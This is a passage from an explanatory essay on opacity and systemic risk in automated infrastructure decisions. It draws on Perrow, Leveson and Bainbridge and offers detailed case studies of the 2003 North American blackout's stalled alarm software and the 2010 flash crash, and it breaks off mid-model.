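# Opacity and systemic risk in automated decision-making in critical infrastructure

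## What opacity and systemic risk mean in automated infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose disruption would seriously harm vital services such as power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications. These systems rely heavily on automated decisions, which are choices that software or a control device makes using a rule or a learned model, and then either carries out or recommends to a person. Critical infrastructure can fail widely even when every device in it works.

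Suppose a hospital keeps vaccines in a cold room. When the mains voltage dips, a transfer switch moves the building to a generator, then moves it back once the mains has been steady for thirty seconds. Each changeover briefly interrupts the supply. After any interruption, the cold room's chiller waits five minutes before restarting, because a quick restart damages the compressor. On a stormy afternoon, the mains dips every four minutes. Each changeover resets the chiller's timer, so the chiller never restarts, and by evening the vaccines have spoiled. Engineers who test the switch and the chiller separately find both in order.

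### Rules, models and agents

Both devices in this invented example follow fixed rules, each with a condition and an action that somebody wrote down. A great deal of infrastructure still runs this way. Developers create a learned model by fitting a large set of numbers to past data, which is called training, and then use the model on new cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, points out that people can generally explain a conclusion that software reaches through explicit symbols and logic. The individual numbers inside a learned model have no such clear meaning. Developers also cannot guarantee that a retrained model will give the same answer as before to an old case.

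An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over time, choosing its own steps and acting without approval for each one. Darius and colleagues use "agent" more broadly, for any active software component from a heating control to a self-driving car, and note that developers still set the overall goal. One control room may contain all of these kinds of software, including a fixed-rule alarm program and a learned forecast of demand.

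### Opacity to whom, and of what

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as those used for fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret. The workings may be open to inspection, but the person who needs to understand them lacks the technical knowledge. Or the system may be a learned model too large and complex for even an expert with full access to understand. A regulator can address secrecy by ordering disclosure, and training or a hired specialist can make up for missing knowledge, but neither remedy does much about the complexity of a learned model.

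Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, adopt Burrell's point that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. A model that an expert could understand in principle may stay opaque in practice because it has too many internal connections to check, or because developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone could finish a full review. Their examples are mainly military, and they exclude rule-based systems as generally transparent. That exclusion seems too broad for infrastructure, given that opacity depends partly on the user. The chiller's five-minute wait might be a single line of code, but it is opaque to a night-shift technician who has never seen the manual.

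Whether a system is opaque depends on who needs to understand it and how soon. In infrastructure, opacity is the inability of a given person or body to learn a system's current state, its decision rule or its interactions with other systems in time to act on them. Investigators can often reconstruct this information over several months, but the operator needed it within minutes.

State, rule and interactions can each be hidden while the others are visible. The technician may not know the chiller's state, which is whether it is running or waiting. Or she may see that it is waiting but not know the rule that makes it wait. Interactions are the hardest to find. The two manufacturers may know everything about their own devices and still not know what happens when a hospital wires them together. Burrell's sources of opacity mostly concern the rule, so they cover only part of what goes wrong in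 infrastructure.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The accident involved hardly any automation, but it shows two forms of opacity. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, analyses the case in *Engineering a Safer World*. The position of the bow doors was a hidden state, because the captain could not see them from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. He could only assume that the crew had closed them. The combined effect of decisions about the ship, the berth, the loading and the timetable was also hidden. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The schedule led the first officer to leave the car deck before anyone had closed the doors. Different people made these decisions, and each decision made sense given what that person knew,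 but none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts interact or because they behave in the same way, even when each part works as designed. The term comes from finance, where it referred to the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some failures of this kind cannot be prevented. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

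The argument rests on two properties. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, leading to sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as links through which effects spread between parts faster than people can step in. Operators of a complex system with slack have time to work out what is going on, and designers of a simple, tightly coupled system can plan the response in advance. When a system has both properties, operators face a sequence that nobody foresaw and have no time to think about it.

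Perrow thought that adding backups and safety devices, the usual remedy, often made things worse, since each addition creates new interactions and encourages people to take more risk. He cites the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this type if an accident would be catastrophic. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary of his book from the American agency for health-care research, says that a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take. It adds that writers on health care cite the rival school more often.

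That rival school studies "high-reliability organisations". Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts granted that Perrow's idea seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but pointed to a few organisations that did complex, dangerous work every day almost without error: the grid managers of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, American air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers in this school attribute this record to habits such as agreeing that safety comes first, learning systematically from near misses, and building in generous redundancy.

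Dulac and colleagues find fault with both sides. They doubt that the school has a usable definition of high reliability. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not, a test that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass. Their more damaging objection is that the school's favourite examples are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If these operations are safe because designers built slack into them, their record supports Perrow's argument.

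Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, or loosen the coupling. They do not need to foresee every accident, just as they can put lifeboats on a ship without listing every way it might sink.

This last exchange does not refute Perrow's diagnosis, but it weakens the case for his pessimism. It also narrows a general dispute to questions an engineer can examine, namely how tightly coupled a given system is and whether recent changes have tightened it. Power grids seem harder to loosen than airspace because a disturbance can cross an interconnected grid in seconds. Reserve capacity provides some slack, but operators cannot delay electricity the way air traffic controllers can hold aircraft.

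### Accidents as failures of control

Perrow reasoned mostly from parts that fail, whereas Leveson starts from accidents in which no part fails. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements and safety as the absence of accidents, so a system can have either without the other.

Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the craft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew it would. Under the specification, such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The spoiled vaccines are another example, since a more reliable chiller would also have waited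 five minutes.

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Her model, STAMP, begins with constraints, the limits a system must stay within to be safe. For example, two aircraft must never come closer than the minimum separation, and the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the surface. Controllers enforce these constraints at many levels, from a device on a pump to managers, regulators and legislators. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. A person who supervises automation also needs a model of the automation and some idea of how both it and the process connect with the rest of the system.

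In these terms, opacity is a gap in feedback, and it can occur far from any control room. Dulac and colleagues describe the contamination of drinking water at Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government water-testing laboratory. The private companies that replaced it were not required to report bacterial contamination to the ministries in charge, so the ministries could no longer provide oversight.

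The control view is more useful for finding missing feedback than for judging how likely a disaster is. After almost any accident, an analyst can name some constraint that nobody enforced, and the model does not give a probability for the next one.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators, including the hardest work. Operators must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. She was writing about process plants and flight decks with computers that followed fixed rules.

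Taking over from an automated system requires skills that decay without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and make the process oscillate. He then cannot tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of his own correction. He also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has to deal with an unusual event without that preparation.

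Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth's work published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system is not working properly. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if designers installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster.

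Her argument bears directly on human oversight, in which a person is responsible for understanding, checking and, if necessary, overriding an automated decision. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for some systems. Wood and Rebera warn that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that the person can intervene. High-frequency trading, for example, moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Where there is time, a person may still fail to intervene because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or to miss what it does not flag.

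Bainbridge's five-page paper rests on a modest number of laboratory and simulator studies with mixed results. Ephrath and Young, for instance, found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training, but she does not claim that automation makes control worse overall. She recommends that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical, and that automatic systems fail obviously. She sees no role for people in responding to failures that develop within seconds. Designers must provide a reliable automatic response to these failures, she argues, and if they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,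 nobody should build the plant. Perrow reaches a similar conclusion, but Bainbridge bases hers on the limits of the operator.

### Three routes to a system-wide failure

A local fault can grow in several ways, and variations on the cold room example illustrate the main ones. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or trips the next. For example, if the hospital moves the stopped chiller's load to a second unit, that unit may overheat and shut down, leaving a third to carry the whole load. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail at once because they share a design, supplier, input or setting. If every hospital in the region has bought the same chiller model, one storm can stop all the chillers, even though no cable or pipe connects them.

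Automated systems can also form a feedback loop, in which one system's action changes another's input and the effect returns to the first. Suppose the chiller draws so much current when it starts that the voltage dips. The dip triggers the transfer switch, the changeover stops the chiller, and five minutes later the chiller starts again and causes another dip. The cycle continues after the storm has passed.

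The remedies differ, and some conflict. Spare capacity and barriers between parts can halt a cascade, but they do not help when identical parts fail together, and neither does a backup of the same make. Diversity helps in that case, but it gives staff more designs to learn. Researchers use the word monoculture when many organisations rely on the same or very similar models or software and so make the same errors. Agreement between systems is then weak evidence that they are right, a point Darius and colleagues make about public agencies whose models share an architecture, training data and criteria of success. To break a feedback loop, somebody must first see all of it, but its parts may belong to different companies.

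For systems that contain AI, Darius and colleagues offer a typology of seventeen risks in seven categories.

| Category | Risks in it |
| --- | --- |
| Communication | Too little interaction for the task; over-reaction to changes in other agents' behaviour; uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | Early errors that later decisions repeat and reinforce |
| Limit (settling into a harmful pattern) | Falling quality when systems train on each other's output; strong coupling; herding; individually rational adaptation that entrenches the pattern |
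| Exit | Distrust that leads some agents to leave the system |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; control by a small group; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Misuse of a shared resource; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; unsafe behaviour from individually safe agents; chaotic behaviour |

In this scheme, "strong coupling" means that agents are so similar, and rely on one another so readily, that they copy each other's errors. This differs from Perrow's "tight coupling", which concerns how fast and how directly effects travel.

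Herding is the risk the study describes most concretely, using a scenario about electricity trading. Several trading programs buy when a favourable forecast crosses their thresholds, and the price rises slightly. Other programs that follow price movements then buy as well, the trade press reports the rise, and the reports prompt more buying. This feedback pushes the price away from the real cost of generation until a shock brings it down. Traders who bet against the trend can steady the market, so its stability depends heavily on the mix of trading strategies.

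The risk closest to Leveson's concern is that individually safe agents can behave unsafely together. Darius and colleagues draw on the computer scientist John Rushby, who identified two ways this can happen. The parts may interact along a path that nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known path. Testing each part alone can miss both problems. In experiments by Erisken and colleagues, the behaviour of groups of language models likewise did not follow from any simple combination of the members' individual results.

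The typology provides little evidence about infrastructure, though. It comes from two constructed scenarios and a review of other people's research, much of it simulations. One simulation, on sharing a scarce resource, used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which newer systems have long since surpassed. The electricity scenario assumes AI agents at every level from the washing machine to cross-border trade, while the study describes human operators as the backbone of present-day grid control. The typology therefore shows which mechanisms are plausible. Estimating how often they occur, and how much damage they do compared with older and simpler faults, requires the record of actual failures.

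Four questions make such records comparable:

1. What was hidden, and from whom? It may have been a state, a rule or an interaction, and an operator may have lacked something that a supplier knew all along.
2. How did the effect spread: by cascade, common-mode failure, feedback or some mixture of them?
3. What could the human operators do, given the time, displays and practice they had?
4. What had institutions and legal rules allowed beforehand, and what did they change afterwards?

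## The North American blackout of 2003: an alarm system that failed without notice

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from northern Ohio across eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. About 50 million people lost electricity, and 61,800 megawatts of demand went unserved. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

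The two governments ordered a joint investigation the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the failure to overgrown trees, poor planning, weak support from regional coordinators, and a control room where the alarm software had stopped without the operators noticing. The software followed fixed rules that programmers had written, and none of it was AI.

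### How operators monitor a grid

Operators monitor and control a transmission grid through an energy management system. Devices in power stations and substations measure voltages and power flows and record whether each switch is open or closed. A central computer collects these readings, in some systems every few seconds, and sends commands back.

Nobody can watch that many readings at once, so the system includes an alarm processor, a program that checks each new reading against set rules. It raises a status alarm when a switch changes position and a limit alarm when a measurement, such as the voltage on a line, leaves its permitted range. Each alarm makes a sound, changes the operators' screen and adds an entry to a log.

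The readings cover only part of the network and contain errors, so a program called a state estimator combines them with a mathematical model of the grid to calculate the voltages and flows everywhere. In the standard method, it searches for the voltages *x* that minimise the sum of (*z* − *h*(*x*))²/σ² over all measurements, where *z* is a measured value, *h*(*x*) is the value the model predicts for it, and σ is the typical size of the measurement's error. If the model treats a line as in service when it is out, *h* is wrong, no *x* fits well, and the estimator fails to reach a solution.

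Another program, contingency analysis, uses the estimate to simulate the loss of important lines and generators. Industry rules required a grid to be able to survive the loss of any single element, a condition engineers call N-1. After such a loss, operators had thirty minutes to make the grid able to survive another.

Several organisations shared this work in Ohio. FirstEnergy, a utility company, operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, responsible for watching a much wider region. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighbouring grid to the south, under a different coordinator, PJM.

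### From the first error to the cascade

At 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave a result with an unacceptably large error because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he corrected the model. He had a good solution by 13:00 but forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because MISO's model had not received the status of the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio. That line had touched a tree and tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:02. The Task Force found that its loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, and it mattered only because it kept the estimator from working. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and twenty minutes passed before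 anyone called PJM to check. The estimator and the contingency analysis returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

FirstEnergy lost a 597-megawatt generator on Lake Erie at 13:31 and had to import more power over its lines. It did not run a contingency analysis afterwards. The automatic analysis had caused problems since the company installed the system in 1995, so staff ran the analysis manually when they had doubts about the grid.

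The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system automatically moved everything on that server, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed thirteen minutes later. This was a common-mode failure, because the transfer carried the fault to the backup. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines at the last value they had received.

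FirstEnergy then lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power towards Cleveland.

| Line | Time of final loss | Power flow, as a share of the line's emergency rating | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | No record that they knew before the blackout, though the company says they found out after a call at 15:36 |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | By 15:56, when they told PJM |
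| Star-South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | 15:45, when AEP called |

Power lines sag as they heat up, but none of these was carrying more than its rating allowed. Each one hit a tree that had grown into the space the company was supposed to keep clear. Poor tree-cutting was the common cause of the losses, and each loss also made further losses more likely by pushing more power onto the remaining lines.

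Power also shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and sixteen of them eventually failed. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, tripped without touching anything. The relay protecting it calculated impedance, which is voltage divided by current. Impedance is low during a short circuit because voltage drops and current rises, but a severe overload on a weakened grid has the same effect. The relay could not distinguish the two and disconnected the line.

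The Task Force identified this as the moment when a local problem became a cascading failure. Many lines that tripped over the next five minutes had relays with a "zone 3" setting, which detects faults well beyond the end of the relay's own line as a backup for other relays. These relays responded to overloads as if they were distant faults and disconnected lines that the grid still needed. Engineers had chosen the settings to protect individual equipment and had not coordinated them to limit a cascade.

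By 16:13, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Quebec was almost unaffected. It exchanges power with its neighbours largely through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily than ordinary lines. The drawback of this looser coupling is that the links cannot provide instant help when a neighbour loses a generator.

### The fault in the alarm software

FirstEnergy's energy management system was the XA/21, made by General Electric. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), its alarm and event routine alone contained about a million lines of code. Engineers from General Electric, FirstEnergy and a consulting firm needed about eight weeks to find the fault.

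They found a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Two parts of the program needed the same stored data. Normally one has to wait while the other writes, but a coding mistake let both write at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Such a loop can occur, for example, in a list where each entry gives the location of the next. If two programs rearrange the list at the same moment, an entry may end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program that follows the list will never reach the end.

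The error occurred only if the two writes happened within milliseconds of each other. To reproduce the failure in a laboratory, the engineers had to insert delays into the code while feeding it alarms. Mike Unum, a manager at the company, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the error, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software.

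Both may be right. Ordinary testing is poor at catching errors that depend on millisecond timing, which is a reason both to prevent them through design and to assume that some will remain and make their effects visible. The manufacturer sent a correction to more than 100 utilities around the world. The fault had not appeared at any of the others, but their shared software had exposed them to a common-mode failure.

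### Why the silence was misleading

When an alarm system works, operators can treat silence as evidence that nothing has failed. Suppose the system reports 99 of every 100 line failures. An operator who has heard no alarm can be fairly confident that no line has failed, and has grounds to doubt a caller who says otherwise. Once the system stops, the operator hears nothing whether or not a line has failed, so silence is no longer evidence. An operator who does not know that the system has stopped will still take silence to mean that no line has failed.

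For almost an hour and a half, FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The Star-South Canton line first touched a tree at 14:27 and reconnected automatically. AEP, which owned the other end of the line, called at 14:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the event. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that equipment at its end had confirmed the event, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Falsely reassured, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own recording as a "fluke", even though its instruments were working.

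An operator at the Perry nuclear plant also called to report voltage spikes, and warned at 15:42 that he did not know how much longer the plant could stay connected. FirstEnergy's operators began to think that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was on another company's grid. At 15:56 one of them still believed that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

The company's computer technicians knew more about the servers than the operators did. The system paged them automatically when remote terminals failed at about 14:20 and again when each server failed. The Task Force found no sign that they told the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and its start-up checks correctly showed every program running, but the alarm program was still stuck. The technicians did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. They learned that alarms were missing only at 15:42,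 when an operator told them, "I think we've got something seriously sick". Only a restart of the whole system would have worked, but by then it would have left the operators with even less information while it was under way, and they decided against it.

FirstEnergy's operators could have handled the failure much more easily if they had known about it. The rest of the energy management system was still collecting accurate data, so they could have checked their lines screen by screen. They could also have asked neighbouring utilities for readings or sent staff to substations. All of this would have been slow, but they would have known to check, and they would have taken AEP's first call seriously. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system was not working properly. FirstEnergy's system had no separate alarm to report that the alarm program had stopped,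 although the manufacturer could have supplied one.

The operators had some reason to suspect a failure. Employees told investigators that alarms had failed before, and one said this was not unusual. The flat lines on the paper charts were also in plain view. But FirstEnergy lacked the wall-sized grid map that many other control rooms used, and its operators kept separate handwritten logs, so clues that one operator had often did not reach the others.

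Operators also could not always use the information they had. MISO received data showing that switches had opened on Harding-Chamberlin, but its operators would have had to look up which line the switches belonged to, and they did not discover the loss of the line until that evening. PJM warned FirstEnergy at 15:56 that Sammis-Star appeared to be over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. PJM was using a limit of 1,076 megavolt-amperes for the line and FirstEnergy was using 1,310. Investigators never established when or why the limits had diverged.

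### Would working alarms have prevented the blackout?

In a February 2004 press statement, GE Energy (2004) disputed accounts that blamed its software. It conceded that the alarm processing had not worked, but argued that operators still had access to accurate information. This is true of the measurements, but an operator with hundreds of screens needs an alarm to know which one to open.

The company had a stronger case when it denied that its software caused the blackout, because alarms would not have cleared the trees that the power lines touched. Alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators about an hour to act between the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line and the loss of the Sammis-Star line, but the outcome would still have depended on what they did. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted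 the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting off customers and few switches that it could operate remotely to do so. Its emergency plans mostly dealt with shortages of generation, and its operators had never trained on a simulator.

AEP and PJM, which recognised an overload, tried to relieve it by rearranging 350 megawatts of power transfers. Later analysis showed that this would have made little difference. The unnoticed alarm failure was therefore one of several conditions for the blackout. A better-informed control room might still have hesitated too long before disconnecting a large part of two cities. Once the cascade had started, nobody could have intervened in time.

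### How voluntary rules became law

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) wrote the rules that FirstEnergy was supposed to follow. The industry had set it up as a voluntary body, funded by regional councils that the utilities paid for. After the blackout, NERC identified seven violations of its policies, but it had no power to penalise FirstEnergy or MISO. The violations included FirstEnergy's failure to return its grid to a safe condition within thirty minutes and MISO's use of out-of-date data for real-time work.

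NERC also had no standard for keeping trees away from lines, and investigators found that FirstEnergy's tree-cutting was about average for the industry. It had no detailed requirement to test critical monitoring software either, so even strict enforcement of the existing rules might not have exposed the weakness in the alarm system.

The Task Force's first of 46 recommendations was that governments make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The US Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Under the Act, an independent reliability organisation drafts standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. Grid companies that break an approved standard can be fined, and the Act set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day. The commission chose NERC as the reliability organisation in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect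 in June 2007.

Other changes addressed the control room. In February 2004 NERC told grid companies to give each operator at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. The Task Force wanted companies to train operators and computer staff to recognise when automation was behaving abnormally, and wanted independent experts to test energy management systems every year. Since 2018 a NERC standard, TOP-010, has required American transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003, although it was technically possible at the time.

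NERC's work now extends to equipment that played little part in 2003. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals on large computing loads to federal regulators in November 2026. These loads include the data centres whose sudden disconnections a later section covers.

### Machine learning in control rooms

Grid companies have used machine learning mainly to make forecasts and advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes more accurate forecasts and tools that give operators real-time recommendations. It presents faster and better-informed decisions as the main benefit.

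Tools that advise on how to run the grid from minute to minute are newer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes their use in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first to reach a control room, offers several plans for relieving overloaded parts of the network, and the operator remains in full control and chooses among them. It helps operators who already know about a problem decide what to do. That could have been useful in 2003 to AEP and PJM, which at 15:35 were working on a remedy that would have achieved little.

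More ambitious systems are in development. In *Control Room of the Future*, America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) describes a project to turn a simulator of the western North American grid into a virtual assistant for operators. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software that connects language models to a grid simulator, so that an engineer can request a study in ordinary words and an AI agent runs it and summarises the result. This is a first step towards use by transmission operators, and the paper lists reliability and trust among the open problems. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, propose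 a similar arrangement for the control room, built around a computer model of the live grid, and have released their code and benchmark so that others can evaluate such systems on their own networks.

Little is known about whether any of this helps operators notice a fault. Experiments that measure this with grid operators are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from other industries. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), for example, uses simulation studies in process control to examine whether data on operators' behaviour can predict if they will respond correctly to an alarm. Benchmarks usually score the software's answers rather than the operators' awareness of a fault. FirstEnergy's computers held correct data throughout the afternoon, but the operators still did not know what was happening.

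Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit cited a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. According to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, unauditable or uneven results are holding back wider use. An expert quoted there said that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The investigators of the 2003 blackout had source code, computer logs and recorded telephone calls, but still needed weeks to explain one stalled program.

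Several lessons of 2003 apply to any kind of software. Operators need to know when a tool has stopped, a backup should not be vulnerable to the same fault as the system it backs up, and technicians should confirm a repair with the people who use the system. Learned models add another difficulty. The monitor required by TOP-010 can detect that a program has stopped, but not that a model running normally has missed a fault, as it may if that type of fault was rare in its training data. The operator would receive no alarm, as happened at FirstEnergy. One way to check for this is to feed the model simulated faults regularly and see whether it reports them, although this only covers faults somebody has thought to simulate.

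## The flash crash of 2010 and the use of AI in finance

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices that were already down about 4% for the day fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion, with the Dow Jones index of large companies down nearly 1,000 points. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who lacked current information about their own grid, traders had plenty of current prices. But they did not know who was selling, how much the seller still had to sell, or what rule the seller was following.

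The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, their staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and the main joint report on 30 September. The selling program at the centre of that report followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning, a distinction that matters only in the later debate about AI in finance.

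### A market without obliged buyers

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors can use it to insure against a fall in the whole market without selling shares. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where unmatched orders wait in an order book. A market is liquid when enough orders are waiting near the current price for someone to trade a large amount without moving the price much.

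Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from sellers and resell to buyers shortly afterwards. They try to hold few contracts at any time. By 2010 the busiest intermediaries were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs can act within thousandths of a second. No rule required them to keep buying when prices fell.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe what traders in this market could see. CME published the quantities waiting at the ten nearest price levels on each side, and the price and size of every trade, but no names. Traders could therefore see heavy selling but could not tell whether it came from one investor carrying out a planned sale or from thousands who had all heard bad news.

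### From the sell order to the five-second pause

At 14:32 Eastern time, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The joint report did not name the firm, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

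The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts on one day in the twelve months before the crash, using staff and several programs that also considered price and time.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Once they held about 3,300 contracts, they began to sell in competition with the program, and between 14:41 and 14:44 they sold about 2,000. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then mostly passed contracts to one another. In the fourteen seconds before 14:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The investigators called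 this "hot potato" trading.

By 14:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total remained in the book, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at CME, halted trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Stop Logic checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then reopened trading with an auction that set a single starting price.

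Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The halt gave buyers time to return before further sales used up the few remaining orders, but nobody can be sure from one event whether the fall would have ended without it. Five seconds is too short for most people to take in what has happened, so the first to respond were probably other programs. Bainbridge had argued that only an automatic response can deal with failures that develop within seconds, and CME's halt was automatic.

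### How the rule fed on the volume it created

Selling a fixed share of volume is a common way to hide a large order. Selling 9% of the volume attracts little notice in a busy market, and the program slows when trading slows. The method relies on volume to indicate how much the market can absorb. On 6 May, volume rose while the number of willing buyers fell, and the program responded to volume. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) described this as positive feedback, in which selling raised volume and higher volume made the program sell faster.

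A small model shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose that other business produces *B* contracts of volume a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute before it reaches someone who keeps it. Volume in minute *t* is then

*V*(*t*) = *B* + 0.09 × *k* × *V*(*t* − 1).

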